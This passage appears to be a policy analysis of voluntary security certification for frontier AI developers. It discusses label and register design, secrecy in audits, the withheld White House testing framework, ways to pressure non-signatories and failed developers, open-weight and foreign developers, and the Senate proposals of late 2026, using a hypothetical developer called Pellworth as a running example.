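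The regulator may be the hardest part of the Gujarat scheme to copy. The dirtiest plants there cleaned up because the regulator could cut off their electricity after an honest report. The accord sets no penalty for a bad report, and a developer could leave an opt-in clearinghouse. Assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally would probably still make the reports more truthful. But the developers whose safeguards most need fixing would have little reason to fix them unless a bad report meant losing something they valued, such as the label or a large government contract.

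## What should the public be told?

Even a truthful audit report helps a hospital only if its staff understand what the assessor examined. Most of them will never open the report. They will see a mark, a line in a sales brochure or an entry in a register, so the label's design determines how much of the assessor's finding they learn.

### What buyers read into a certificate

A Common Criteria certificate means only that one version of a product, in one configuration, met the maker's own claims. In *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (Zorz, 2026), Mariia Bakhtina, a research specialist in a Masaryk University group that studies these certificates, says that "certified" sounds to most people like a verdict that the product meets every criterion it should. Buyers also commonly take a certificate to mean that the product has no vulnerabilities.

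FIPS 140, a US standard, covers only the part of a product that does the encryption, so a buyer learns nothing from a FIPS certificate about the rest of the product. A certificate can also become outdated, since most of the flaws that the group matched to certified products became public only after certification. A buyer can't learn from a product's certification documents whether the certificate is still active or how the product compares with competing products.

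A certificate can cover much less than buyers expect. Janovsky and colleagues cite the certification report for a network camera, which assumed that "attackers have no chance to connect any malicious devices" to the camera's local network. The laboratory therefore probably never tested the network connection, even though most buyers would expect an attack to come from there.

The group's data describe products and their flaws, so Bakhtina's account of buyers is an expert's observation, not a measurement. Small user studies suggest she is right. In *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?* (2025), researchers put an icon beside the password manager features whose code had passed a mathematical check. Six of ten participants correctly named those features. Three thought the check covered the whole program, and one of them explained, "I saw the icon in several places".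 With ten participants, the true share of users who would make this mistake could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But a badge on a company's home page would give readers much less help than this icon, which sat right next to the features it covered.

DIN, the German standards institute, reports a similar mistake with the German government's security label for connected devices. In a limited survey, consumers generally found the label helpful, but some took its fixed part as a guarantee of security, which it isn't. The survey left out the label's updatable part, which might have corrected that impression.

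It is less clear whether labels make people trust a product more. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reviews earlier work with mixed results. Seals on shopping websites raised trust, but a 2024 study of AI certification labels found no effect. One theory in the review may explain the difference: a label raises trust in a system that seems fairly untrustworthy, but adds nothing once the system seems trustworthy enough. If that is right, a label most benefits developers that buyers would otherwise doubt, which is another reason to expect those developers to want one.

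### Choosing what the label shows

A single mark is easy to recognise, and a purchasing officer can write it into a contract in one line. But the scheme has to set one threshold for everyone. If the threshold is low, Pellworth carries the same mark as a company that could keep out an intelligence agency, and neither gains anything by doing more than the minimum. If it is high, few developers have the mark and buyers can't tell the rest apart.

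Graded levels give developers a reason to improve and let a hospital and a defence ministry require different levels. But buyers could easily mistake a level that describes the depth of an audit for a grade of the developer's security. If a scheme combined the two in one number, buyers could not distinguish a thorough audit that found modest defences from a quick one that reported excellent defences. It would be better to describe the audit's depth and the developer's security separately, in words.

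The label could apply to the developer or to the model. A developer label suits safeguards that stay in place from one model to the next, such as the rule on copying weights, and it doesn't lapse with every release. But a patient who sees it on a hospital's chatbot will probably think someone has checked the chatbot's advice. A model label is closer to what customers use, but it goes out of date quickly, and buyers may assume that a company with a well-tested model also guards it well. A scheme could avoid much of this confusion by giving each developer one entry for its company-wide controls, with a separate result for each model version listed beneath it.

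An expiry date stops a company from advertising an old result indefinitely, but people may assume that everything is fine until then. That assumption can be badly wrong. Verizon found that only 28% of companies still complied fully with the payment-card standard less than a year after validation. If companies lapsed at a steady rate, half would have done so within about six and a half months. With no checks in between, only about 8% would still comply fully at the end of a two-year term like Pellworth's. Many of those lapses may have been minor, but the label should still show the date of the last check as prominently as the expiry date.

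A searchable register lets a buyer confirm that a badge is genuine and compare suppliers. It also helps people find other products that share a newly discovered flaw. Researchers who broke the encryption in a Google security key spent half a day to a day searching by hand for certified products with the same weakness. Janovsky and colleagues repeated the search in 15 minutes with the sec-certs tool and found 15 more certificates that might be affected. They recommend that every certificate have a unique identifier and that schemes publish their data in a form computers can read. An AI register would also need to list the products that other companies build on each model.

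A register can mislead people about the developers that aren't in it. An unlisted developer may have failed the assessment, may have refused to apply, or may be waiting for an assessor, and the scheme shouldn't leave readers to guess which.

Suspensions are harder to publish well. Janovsky and colleagues found 43 Common Criteria certificates that had lasted less than a year, but the public record doesn't show whether someone withdrew them or always meant them to end early. Only two of the products had a known flaw, so the researchers suspect most of the certificates ended for other reasons. They want schemes to publish the reason each time, because the maker may prefer not to explain. They also suggest automatic status checks like those for website certificates. A hospital's purchasing software could similarly check Pellworth's status before each order.

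When it suspends Pellworth's certificate, the scheme could state at once that the company missed a deadline to restore a required control, and publish the rest after the repair. If the register said only "suspended", customers might think that someone had stolen the weights, but explaining that engineers had switched off the approval rule at the second data centre would show a thief where to try. The scheme should also publish how many audits it carries out each year and how many find faults. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether a register with no suspensions means that companies are careful or that assessors are doing too little.

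### The US Cyber Trust Mark

The United States has been trying to introduce a public security mark for connected household devices. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) created the voluntary programme in 2024. Its label combines a government mark, the Cyber Trust Mark, which stands for baseline security, with a QR code that links to a registry entry about the product. The entry includes how long the manufacturer promises security support and how to set the device up safely. Accredited laboratories are to test the products.

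A layered label keeps the mark simple and puts the detail in a second layer, which buyers can reach by scanning a code. In interviews for *Ask the Experts* (2020), consumers wanted a security and privacy label at the point of sale, but four of the 15 thought a layered design was not ideal because scanning a code in a shop is inconvenient, especially for older people. Few shoppers may read the second layer, but one interviewee pointed out that it can still help them because experts read it and pass on what they find. A hospital's purchasing officer can use the second layer more easily than a shopper, since she reads documents at a desk and may have security staff to ask.

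In ITPro's *US eyes 'Cyber Trust Mark' to lock down IoT frailties*, Roger Grimes of the security-training company KnowBe4 liked the QR code but thought the mark itself meant too little. He objected that a manufacturer could build in a default password, one of the best-known weaknesses in internet-connected devices, and keep the mark as long as it told customers. A careful manufacturer and a careless one could therefore use the same mark, and a shopper would have to scan the code and read the entry to tell them apart. Grimes contrasted this with the safety mark on a lamp, which shoppers don't need to scan.

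The objection is a good one, although disclosure may lead a manufacturer to remove a default password rather than advertise it. The same weakness would be worse in an AI label. Pellworth could switch off its two-person rule, say so in the register, and keep the badge on its website. The mark should require a minimum that disclosure can't replace, and the second layer should hold the details buyers need to compare developers above that minimum.

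Nobody knows yet how shoppers will respond to the Cyber Trust Mark, because the programme has had trouble getting started. UL Solutions, the testing company chosen to run it, withdrew after the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, investigated its connections to China. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Picks ioXt Alliance to Head Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026) reports that the FCC took nearly four months to name a replacement, the ioXt Alliance. The FCC gave ioXt the job of planning a publicity campaign and recommending further standards, test procedures and label designs, so much of the programme was still unsettled in April 2026.

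In October Olivia Trusty, the commissioner in charge of the rollout, hoped that products with the Cyber Trust Mark would reach shoppers within a year (DiMolfetta, 2026, *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year*). The FCC also proposed that manufacturers renew each certification every three years. *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026) adds that baby monitors, home security cameras and products for children might need more frequent checks after they go on sale, because a hacked one could do more harm. The public has until 23 December to comment. Three years may be too long for AI developers, who could replace their models many times before the first renewal.

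### What has to stay secret?

Much of what an assessor learns would help an attacker, such as where Pellworth stores its weights, which alarms its staff were slow to answer, and which prompts got past its misuse filter. Test questions also need to stay secret, because a developer that knew them could train its model on the answers, and a good score would then mean very little. The results of classified tests cannot be published in full.

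Common Criteria laboratories usually keep their steps, tools and results confidential, so nobody else can repeat their work. Janovsky and colleagues argue that this secrecy and the laboratories' dependence on makers' fees undermine the credibility of the whole system. They want laboratories to automate at least some tests and publish them with the results. An AI scheme could easily automate and publish a test that compares a model's weights with the approved version, because knowing the method doesn't help anyone cheat, but it could not safely publish attack prompts that still work.

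The conflict shrinks if the scheme decides separately who may read each finding and when. Anyone could immediately see the scope, result, date and assessor. A hospital's security staff could read the exceptions under a confidentiality agreement, as customers do with SOC 2 reports. The public could learn about the backup account once Pellworth had fixed it. Only the assessor, the developer and perhaps a regulator would see storage locations and working attack prompts.

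Without this information, the public knows only that a developer passed. People who trust the government will probably read too much into that result, and people who don't will ignore it, even if the testing was excellent.

### Federal tests as a seal of inspection

Something like this could happen with the voluntary model tests under EO 14409. Banks and other regulated companies may soon treat the tests as close to a seal of inspection, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026). The article appeared the day after the administration announced that it had finalised its plans, but the administration had not yet released the test metrics, the reporting requirements or its plans for disclosing results. PYMNTS expected those details to determine whether the tests would help companies manage risk or become another formality for vendors.

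A bank that relied on a trusted-vendor label could be badly misled, because the government's tests don't cover the developer's security. A model that crosses the government's threshold is more dangerous in the wrong hands, yet its developer could truthfully advertise that federal experts had spent 30 days examining it, even if its security were poor.

The government could prevent this mistake by requiring developers to accompany any mention of the tests with a notice such as "The government tested this model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. It did not assess the developer's security." The notice would reveal nothing secret, because both facts are already in the published order.

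Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested details of the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August 2026 and sued four government bodies for them on 1 September. The complaint describes a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. Allen (2026) sets out the organisation's case in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, arguing that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products and which customers get access, without oversight from Congress, the public or outside experts. He adds that the administration has previously used its regulatory powers to reward and punish companies, so the public shouldn't have to assume it is acting in good faith.

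The claim about choosing which companies can release products goes further than the order, which lets developers decline the tests. The claim about customers is stronger, since the government does help select the trusted partners. Either way, a buyer who might rely on the tests has good reason to want to know how they work.

The government first produced 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, considered this response "very partly" revealing. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to a few kinds of record, including the text of the framework, the names of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the scheme. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that on 30 October the government refused to release any of the records it had found, despite a September agreement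 with Protect Democracy.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of the 30 withheld records, which total 60 pages. One is the seven-page framework, dated 31 July. Another is a draft executive order that discusses legal authority. The other 28 are messages to AI companies about which trusted partners may have early access to a model.

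The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and cited a 2015 law that protects information companies share about cyber threats. It also said the names of the trusted partners came from confidential customer lists, and that some records contained legal advice or private deliberations within the executive branch. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these arguments by 6 November.

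The case for withholding the partners' names is fairly strong. Companies might stop sharing customer lists if they expected the lists to become public, and a thief who wanted an unreleased model could use the names to look for the partner with the weakest security. The case for withholding all seven pages of the framework is harder to assess. The government says it cannot separate any part that is safe to release. That may be true of the thresholds, but it seems less likely for ordinary rules, such as whether a developer may advertise its result. A judge can read the withheld records in private and decide whether the government is right, much as an assessor can read Pellworth's storage log and report a conclusion to people who cannot see it.

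### Two labels for Pellworth

Suppose the hospital group is considering Pellworth's model for answering patients' questions, and its purchasing officer finds this sentence on the company's website:

> Pellworth is a Trusted AI Vendor whose safeguards meet rigorous security standards.

Now suppose she finds this entry in a public register instead:

> Pellworth's protection of model weights met all 38 requirements in version 1.2 of the standard, one of them after a repair. It is rated Level 2 of 5, which means the measures are meant to stop moderate efforts by professional hackers. Tillmoor Assurance, an accredited firm that Pellworth chose and paid, assessed the measures from 2 to 13 March 2026 by inspecting records and testing controls on site. The certification expires on 13 March 2028 unless it is suspended sooner. At Site A, it covers weight storage, training computers, and the staff accounts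 that can reach them. It does not cover other sites, the computers that run the model for customers, protection of customer data, misuse filters, or the model's behaviour.

| The officer's question | What she can conclude from the sentence | What she can conclude from the register entry |
|---|---|---|
| Did an outsider check? | Nothing; Pellworth may have assessed itself. | A named firm did, though Pellworth was its client. |
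| Could someone steal the weights? | Nothing definite. | In March 2026, Site A had measures against professional hackers. The entry makes no claim about intelligence agencies. |
| Will the model give patients safe answers? | Nothing, though "trusted" may suggest that it will. | Nobody assessed this. |
| Are patients' records safe with Pellworth? | Nothing, though "safeguards" may suggest that they are. | Nobody assessed this. |
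| Is the finding still current? | Nothing; the sentence has no date. | The certificate is valid if the register shows no suspension, but conditions may have changed since March. |
| Is Pellworth better protected than a rival? | Nothing, if the rival uses the same sentence. | She can compare levels if the rival's entry has the same version and scope. |

The officer might conclude from the sentence that she has finished her checks. The register entry shows her that the two questions that matter most to patients are still open, so she can ask Pellworth for evidence on both. She may even decide that the certificate is secondary for her hospital, because a theft of the weights would hurt Pellworth more directly than it would hurt her patients.

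The longer entry has drawbacks. A hurried reader may take "2 of 5" for a poor grade, although it may be enough for a company of Pellworth's size. A thief can also read the list of exclusions and look for weaknesses in the excluded areas. But an exclusion isn't evidence of a weakness, and buyers need to know about it. The name "Site A" keeps the data centre's address out of public view, and the scheme could give the address to customers who have a reason to ask.

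Precise wording can also make a false statement more convincing. If Pellworth could write its own entry, it could invent the 38 requirements as easily as it could write the vague sentence. The scheme should therefore write and publish the entry, taking the result directly from the assessor. A developer that had only attested to its own safeguards would appear in the same format, with "none" beside "Assessor".

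## What happens to developers that do not sign, or that fail?

Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where six companies agreed to the accord, but neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed it. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that the accord sets no penalties, so the two companies broke no rule by not signing. Their reasons are unclear.

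Microsoft, at least, probably wasn't objecting to safety rules in general. Its *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), published in December, calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release, which goes further than the accord. Microsoft and Amazon also have written policies on severe AI risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares these with the policies of ten other developers, including all six signatories, and lists protecting model weights as a common element. These policies are only the companies' own statements, but the signatories have so far offered buyers little more. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the six had already adopted several of the accord's practices. They therefore had to change little to sign, so knowing which developers signed doesn't help a buyer much.

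The absence of Microsoft and Amazon matters more because they also run other companies' models. A hospital can buy Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud service, so a signatory's model runs on a non-signatory's computers. A label for Anthropic would not cover those computers unless it was written to include them. OpenAI, a signatory, asks governments in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* to set security requirements for companies that host models as well as for those that develop them.

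### Meta, xAI and the European code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but the AI Act binds developers whether or not they sign. The code gives them one way to show that they comply. In July 2025 Meta declined to sign. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright.

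The European Commission said that developers that did not sign would have to prove their compliance by other means. They could also expect more requests for information and for access to their models, because officials would know less about how they worked. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual sales of $200 billion, the maximum is $6 billion.

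Meta refused to sign a detailed code backed by law, but its chief executive later drafted the White House accord, which is short and has no penalties. This suggests that buyers should check what a company has signed before giving it credit for signing.

### Six ways to make a label matter

A voluntary label affects non-signatories only if somebody treats them differently. Six groups of people could do so.

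| Lever | Who holds it | Whom it reaches | What a signatory that fails could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government purchasing | Agencies, and the legislators who set their rules | Developers that sell to the government | New orders, then existing contracts |
| Private contracts | Hospitals, banks and other customers | Developers that want their business | Payments, or the contract |
| Insurance | Insurers | Developers and customers that want cover | Cheap cover, or the policy itself |
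| Legal protection | Legislators and courts | Developers that someone might sue | Its defence against claims about the period when it did not comply |
| Access to computing | Cloud companies, chip sellers and the governments that regulate them | Developers that need to rent or buy computers | Capacity to train its next model |
| Statute | Legislators, regulators and courts | Every developer the law covers | Money in fines, or permission to release a model |

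**Government purchasing** is the easiest place to start because a department can change its own contract terms without waiting for developers to join anything. The Pentagon's scheme for checking contractors' security was meant to work this way until the department suspended its outside assessments. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a proposal to introduce new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. Officials could learn from the reports that a contractor's safeguards had failed, but voluntary guidance wouldn't give them a standard for deciding when to stop buying.

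A developer can escape this pressure by giving up government work. The government may also struggle to apply it to a supplier it depends on. If analysts use one developer's model every day and only two or three others are as good, the department will be tempted to accept another repair plan.

Private contracts can be more precise. The hospital group could require Pellworth to report a suspension within two working days. The contract could also let the group stop adding new uses of the model immediately, and leave without paying a fee if the suspension lasted 90 days. A small clinic has much less bargaining power and usually has to accept the developer's standard terms, so a scheme could help by publishing template clauses. Hospitals that buy a product built on Pellworth's model would also need the software company selling it to pass on the notice.

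**Insurers** can punish false statements quickly. In 2022 the US insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a cyber policy after an attack on its customer, International Control Services. Travelers alleged that the company had claimed to use multifactor authentication but used it only to protect its firewall. The company agreed to the cancellation. A developer whose policy depended on the label could similarly lose its cover after an incident.

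But insurers care about losses they have to pay for. If thieves used a stolen copy of Pellworth's model to attack a power company, Pellworth's insurer would lose money only if Pellworth was liable. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has drafted legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. A law like that would give insurers more reason to check safeguards, although they would still struggle to set a fair premium with so few thefts on record.

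**Legal protection** rewards developers that comply instead of punishing those that stay out. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as ISO 27001 or FedRAMP. The company must have followed the programme, so a certificate alone isn't enough. Under a similar law for AI, Pellworth would keep its defence if a theft happened while the two-person rule was working, but lose it if engineers had already switched the rule off.

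**Limits on computing power** could affect developers that have no government contracts. Microsoft wants legislation that would let governments respond to dangerous AI activities in steps, starting with requests for more information and testing and possibly ending with restrictions on computing power. It also wants cloud companies to identify any customer renting enough computing power to train a frontier model, and whoever ultimately controls that customer.

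Cutting off a developer's access to cloud computing is a powerful sanction, but it doesn't work on a developer that owns its data centres, and it can't undo training that has already finished. Cloud companies shouldn't decide alone when to use it, because Microsoft and Amazon develop models themselves and would be deciding whether to cut off a competitor. It would also be far too harsh a response to a failure such as three backup copies without approvals.

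Only a statute can put pressure on a developer that wants nothing from anyone else. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, already requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased model weights, and to report serious safety incidents. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in carrying out the law to matter well beyond the state.

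SB 53 makes a developer's published promises legally enforceable, even if the developer declined to sign the accord, but it doesn't require an independent audit of these safeguards. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year, so a company of Pellworth's size would probably be exempt from them.

### When a certified developer fails

Web browsers offer an example of how to withdraw trust from a large company. A browser keeps a list of companies that may vouch for the identity of websites. After several years of compliance failures at Entrust, one of these companies, Google announced in June 2024 that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates later that year. Certificates that Entrust had already issued kept working until they expired, so its customers had time to find another supplier. In early 2025 Entrust agreed to sell its certificate business.

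Google could do this because websites had other suppliers to choose from and could hardly risk losing Chrome's users. The operators of an AI scheme would have a harder decision. If 200 hospitals used Pellworth's model to sort patients' messages, an overnight ban could do more immediate harm than the disabled approval rule. The operators might therefore hesitate to act, and Pellworth might count on that.

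Smaller penalties are more credible threats. On the first day of a suspension, customers could stop placing new orders but keep the services they already used. After 90 days without a repair, the scheme could withdraw the certificate, and customers could begin to move to other suppliers. To regain the certificate, Pellworth would need a full assessment from a different firm. The scheme should withdraw the certificate sooner if Pellworth hid the fault than if it reported it, or Pellworth's engineers would learn not to report faults.

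The scheme also has to avoid making failure much worse than never applying. Suppose Pellworth thinks it has a 70% chance of passing. A pass would bring in $10 million, and a public failure would cost it $50 million more than staying out. On average it would lose $8 million by applying, so it would rather stay out. If customers treated a failed applicant the same as a developer that had never applied, Pellworth would gain $7 million on average by applying. Customers should therefore place the same limits on new orders from both, and governments should reserve extra penalties for lying and for breaking contracts.

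The scheme also needs a rule for developers that leave. A developer that expects a critical report could leave and announce that it has "chosen another approach". The scheme could prevent this by finishing any investigation already under way and recording in the register that the developer left before the result. Developers would have to accept that condition when they join, since the scheme would have little power over them once they left.

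### Developers that publish their weights

A developer that lets anyone download its model's weights would fail any requirement to protect them from theft, even if it had been open about releasing them. If buyers then took the missing label as a sign of carelessness, the scheme would penalise the developer for its business model rather than for poor security.

Several other requirements still make sense. Until publication, the developer should guard the weights as carefully as any other developer would, because it may decide after testing not to publish them. It should publish a signed hash so users can check that nobody has altered their copy. It should also test the model on the assumption that users will remove its safety training and filters, since anyone with the weights can try.

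The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) describes a plan by Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, that includes specialised standards for open-source models. The standards would aim to reduce catastrophic misuse and give developers of these models clear guidance. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) lists open-weight security among the priorities that Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations has suggested for the task force.

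Withdrawing a label has little effect on weights that are already public. Suppose testers discover in June that a model published in March can help people make a dangerous virus. The developer can remove the file from its website and warn users, but thousands of copies may remain. For open-weight models, the check before release matters much more than the threat of losing the label. After release, whoever runs the model has more control over it than the developer does, so a bank that downloads an open model needs evidence about its own computers and filters, or about those of the company it pays to host the model.

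### Foreign developers

A US label could exclude a foreign developer even if its security were good. A Chinese company might refuse to let American assessors inspect its data centres, or the Chinese government might forbid the inspection. Many American buyers wouldn't trust a certificate from a Chinese government laboratory. American developers would have the same problem if China demanded to inspect them.

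Friendly countries can solve part of this by accepting each other's assessments. Roughly 30 countries recognise Common Criteria certificates from other members, but generally only at the lower levels of assurance. For the most sensitive products, governments still prefer laboratories they control. Microsoft proposes a similar arrangement for AI, in which governments would recognise credible foreign assessments that use equivalent requirements and methods. A French developer could then show American customers its European result without paying for a second audit.

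Chinese developers are a harder case. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* reports that Cantwell and 16 other senators asked for a formal agreement on guardrails and global standards for developing, testing and using frontier models. Even if the two countries agreed on a standard, they would still need to trust the people who checked it. Until they do, the register could list a Chinese developer as "not assessed" and let buyers decide. The government could refuse to buy from the developer on other grounds, but it should state those grounds separately so that buyers don't mistake a foreign policy decision for an assessor's finding.

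### Small firms, and the fear of a closed club

The most common objection to a label is that it will protect the largest companies from competition. Chen (2026), in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*, makes this argument about the accord, whose signatories can absorb compliance costs that would burden smaller rivals. Audit costs support the argument. Brundage and colleagues estimated that the lightest of their audits would cost $300,000 to $600,000. This is 3% to 6% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $10 million, but at most 0.006% for one that takes in $10 billion.

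Besides the expense, a small firm may have to wait behind six rich customers because there are few qualified assessors. Large companies can also lend staff to the committees that write the requirements, and those staff will naturally describe the controls their employers already have. Daws reports that Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, may permit an industry self-regulator. The companies with the most to gain from a difficult standard could then write it.

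Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, shows how buyers' caution can favour large suppliers. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology services used by more than 27,000 websites. In the week after enforcement began in 2018, the websites' use of these services for EU visitors fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, and a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17%. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely. Hospitals might likewise respond to an AI label by dropping small developers simply because a famous name feels safer.

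Supporters reply that a scheme can scale its requirements to risk. Cantwell's framework calls for "proportionate safeguards", and Microsoft wants outside scrutiny to increase as risk grows. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are not yet among the most capable, begins with preliminary tests that need few resources. It requires little more unless a model crosses the danger thresholds, which triggers stricter measures.

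This answers much of the objection if the scheme measures risk by what a model can do. Company size is a poor measure of risk because a company with 20 employees could train a model that is excellent at designing pathogens, while one with 20,000 could sell a model that only sorts invoices. Exempting all small firms would leave the 20-person company unchecked. A poor company with a dangerous model therefore needs help with the cost of meeting the standard, such as a subsidy from an industry levy, rather than a lower standard.

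The scheme can cut some costs without weakening the checks. If Pellworth rents space in a data centre that another assessor has already examined, its own assessor needs to look only at the parts Pellworth controls, such as its staff accounts and its approval rule. The scheme could also reserve some assessors' time for small applicants. Many small companies that sell AI products don't train models, so a scheme for developers should leave them out, and buyers shouldn't expect them to carry its label.

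Scaling doesn't remove the advantage large companies get from writing the rules. Public drafts and seats for smaller developers would help. So would performance standards, which let a small firm find a cheap way to meet them.

### What Congress was considering in late 2026

On 29 September, the day the companies signed the accord, an objection in the Senate stopped a bill for AI safety reviews. A single senator can block a bill when its supporters try to pass it without a recorded vote, so the objection doesn't show how many senators opposed the bill.

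Negotiations on a larger bill had already begun. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on talks between senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat). Their draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws, possibly including California's. As of mid-September, the senators had published no text, and the negotiators still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

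A coalition of advocacy groups objected to part of this approach in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, want the government to set binding standards and require independent audits, but they also want states to remain free to add stricter rules. A single national standard behind a label would spare developers from several similar audits, but states could no longer correct it if it turned out to be weak.

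Cantwell, who was not part of those negotiations, published her framework on 7 October. NIST would write the standards, and developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit had confirmed that it met them. The audit would in effect be a licence. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) notes that the framework contains no legislative text and leaves enforcement open. A committee aide said enforcement could include civil or criminal penalties, depending on the violation.

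Six days later, Cantwell and Republican senator Mike Rounds wrote to Clayton and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science policy director. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, they want NIST and its AI testing centre to write standards faster, with enough money and experts to keep up with the technology. They also want federal laboratories and qualified outside firms to be able to test advanced models independently. These steps would be useful whether or not certification stays voluntary, which may be why a Republican and a Democrat could agree on them.

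The November proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, calls for a team of federal examiners to work at each company that develops the most advanced models, in addition to published hazard levels. The examiners would have full access to buildings and models and check whether the safeguards matched each model's risk and protected it from theft and misuse. The proposal compares them to the Pentagon staff who work inside weapons factories.

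The proposal is clearest about penalties for companies that supply AI for high-risk military and intelligence work. Those that knowingly hid serious risks, recklessly ignored warning signs or misrepresented their systems' safety could face civil liability and penalties if harm resulted. The consequences for a company that sells only to hospitals are less clear. The proposal limits the examiners to national security, so they would have no say over business decisions or the opinions a model expresses. Resident examiners may become too friendly with the people they see every day, which is a reason to rotate them.

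### The case against making certification compulsory

One of the best arguments against compulsory certification, and one that doesn't assume AI is safe, is that nobody yet knows how to measure much of what a law would require. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) does not oppose outside assessment, but it explains why measurement is difficult. Assessors still struggle to build tests that reliably measure what they want to know, people disagree about which risks matter most, and it is hard to predict how customers will use a model. A bad test in a voluntary scheme wastes some money and misleads some buyers, but in a compulsory scheme it could keep a useful model off the market or give a dangerous one the government's approval.

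There may also be too few assessors. Suppose 20 developers each release four models a year, and a qualified team needs six weeks to audit each model. If a team can do eight audits a year, the country needs ten teams. With only five, 40 of the 80 models would still be waiting at the end of the first year, and the queue would grow by another 40 the next year. The government would then have to delay models that might help hospitals and cyber defenders, or accept inadequate audits.

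Officials could also abuse a power to block models. They could favour a company whose executives support the president, or delay one that has criticised him, and justify the decision with evidence too secret to publish. The right to go to court helps, but if a developer takes nine months to win, its model may already be out of date. Voluntary certification gives officials less power over companies, and a private buyer who distrusts the government's judgement can ignore the label.

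A national law might move risky work instead of stopping it. Developers could train models abroad, and customers could download foreign open-weight models that no American assessor had seen. Legislators could reduce this problem by applying the law to every model sold in the United States, wherever its developer is based, but free downloads would be much harder to control.

These arguments are strongest against compulsory tests of how each new model behaves, because those tests are unreliable and developers would need them often. They are weaker against compulsory audits of how a company guards its weights. Assessors already know how to do these audits and needn't repeat them for every new model, so the queue would be much shorter. The power to order a company to restore a missing approval rule is also harder to abuse than the power to decide that a model is too dangerous to sell.

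The case for compulsion is strongest for the security of model weights. If thieves steal the weights of a model that can plan cyberattacks, the victims may be people who never bought anything from its developer, so they couldn't have protected themselves by choosing a labelled vendor. Without a legal requirement, a developer that refuses to sign, and whose customers don't mind, will guard its weights only as well as its own interests require.
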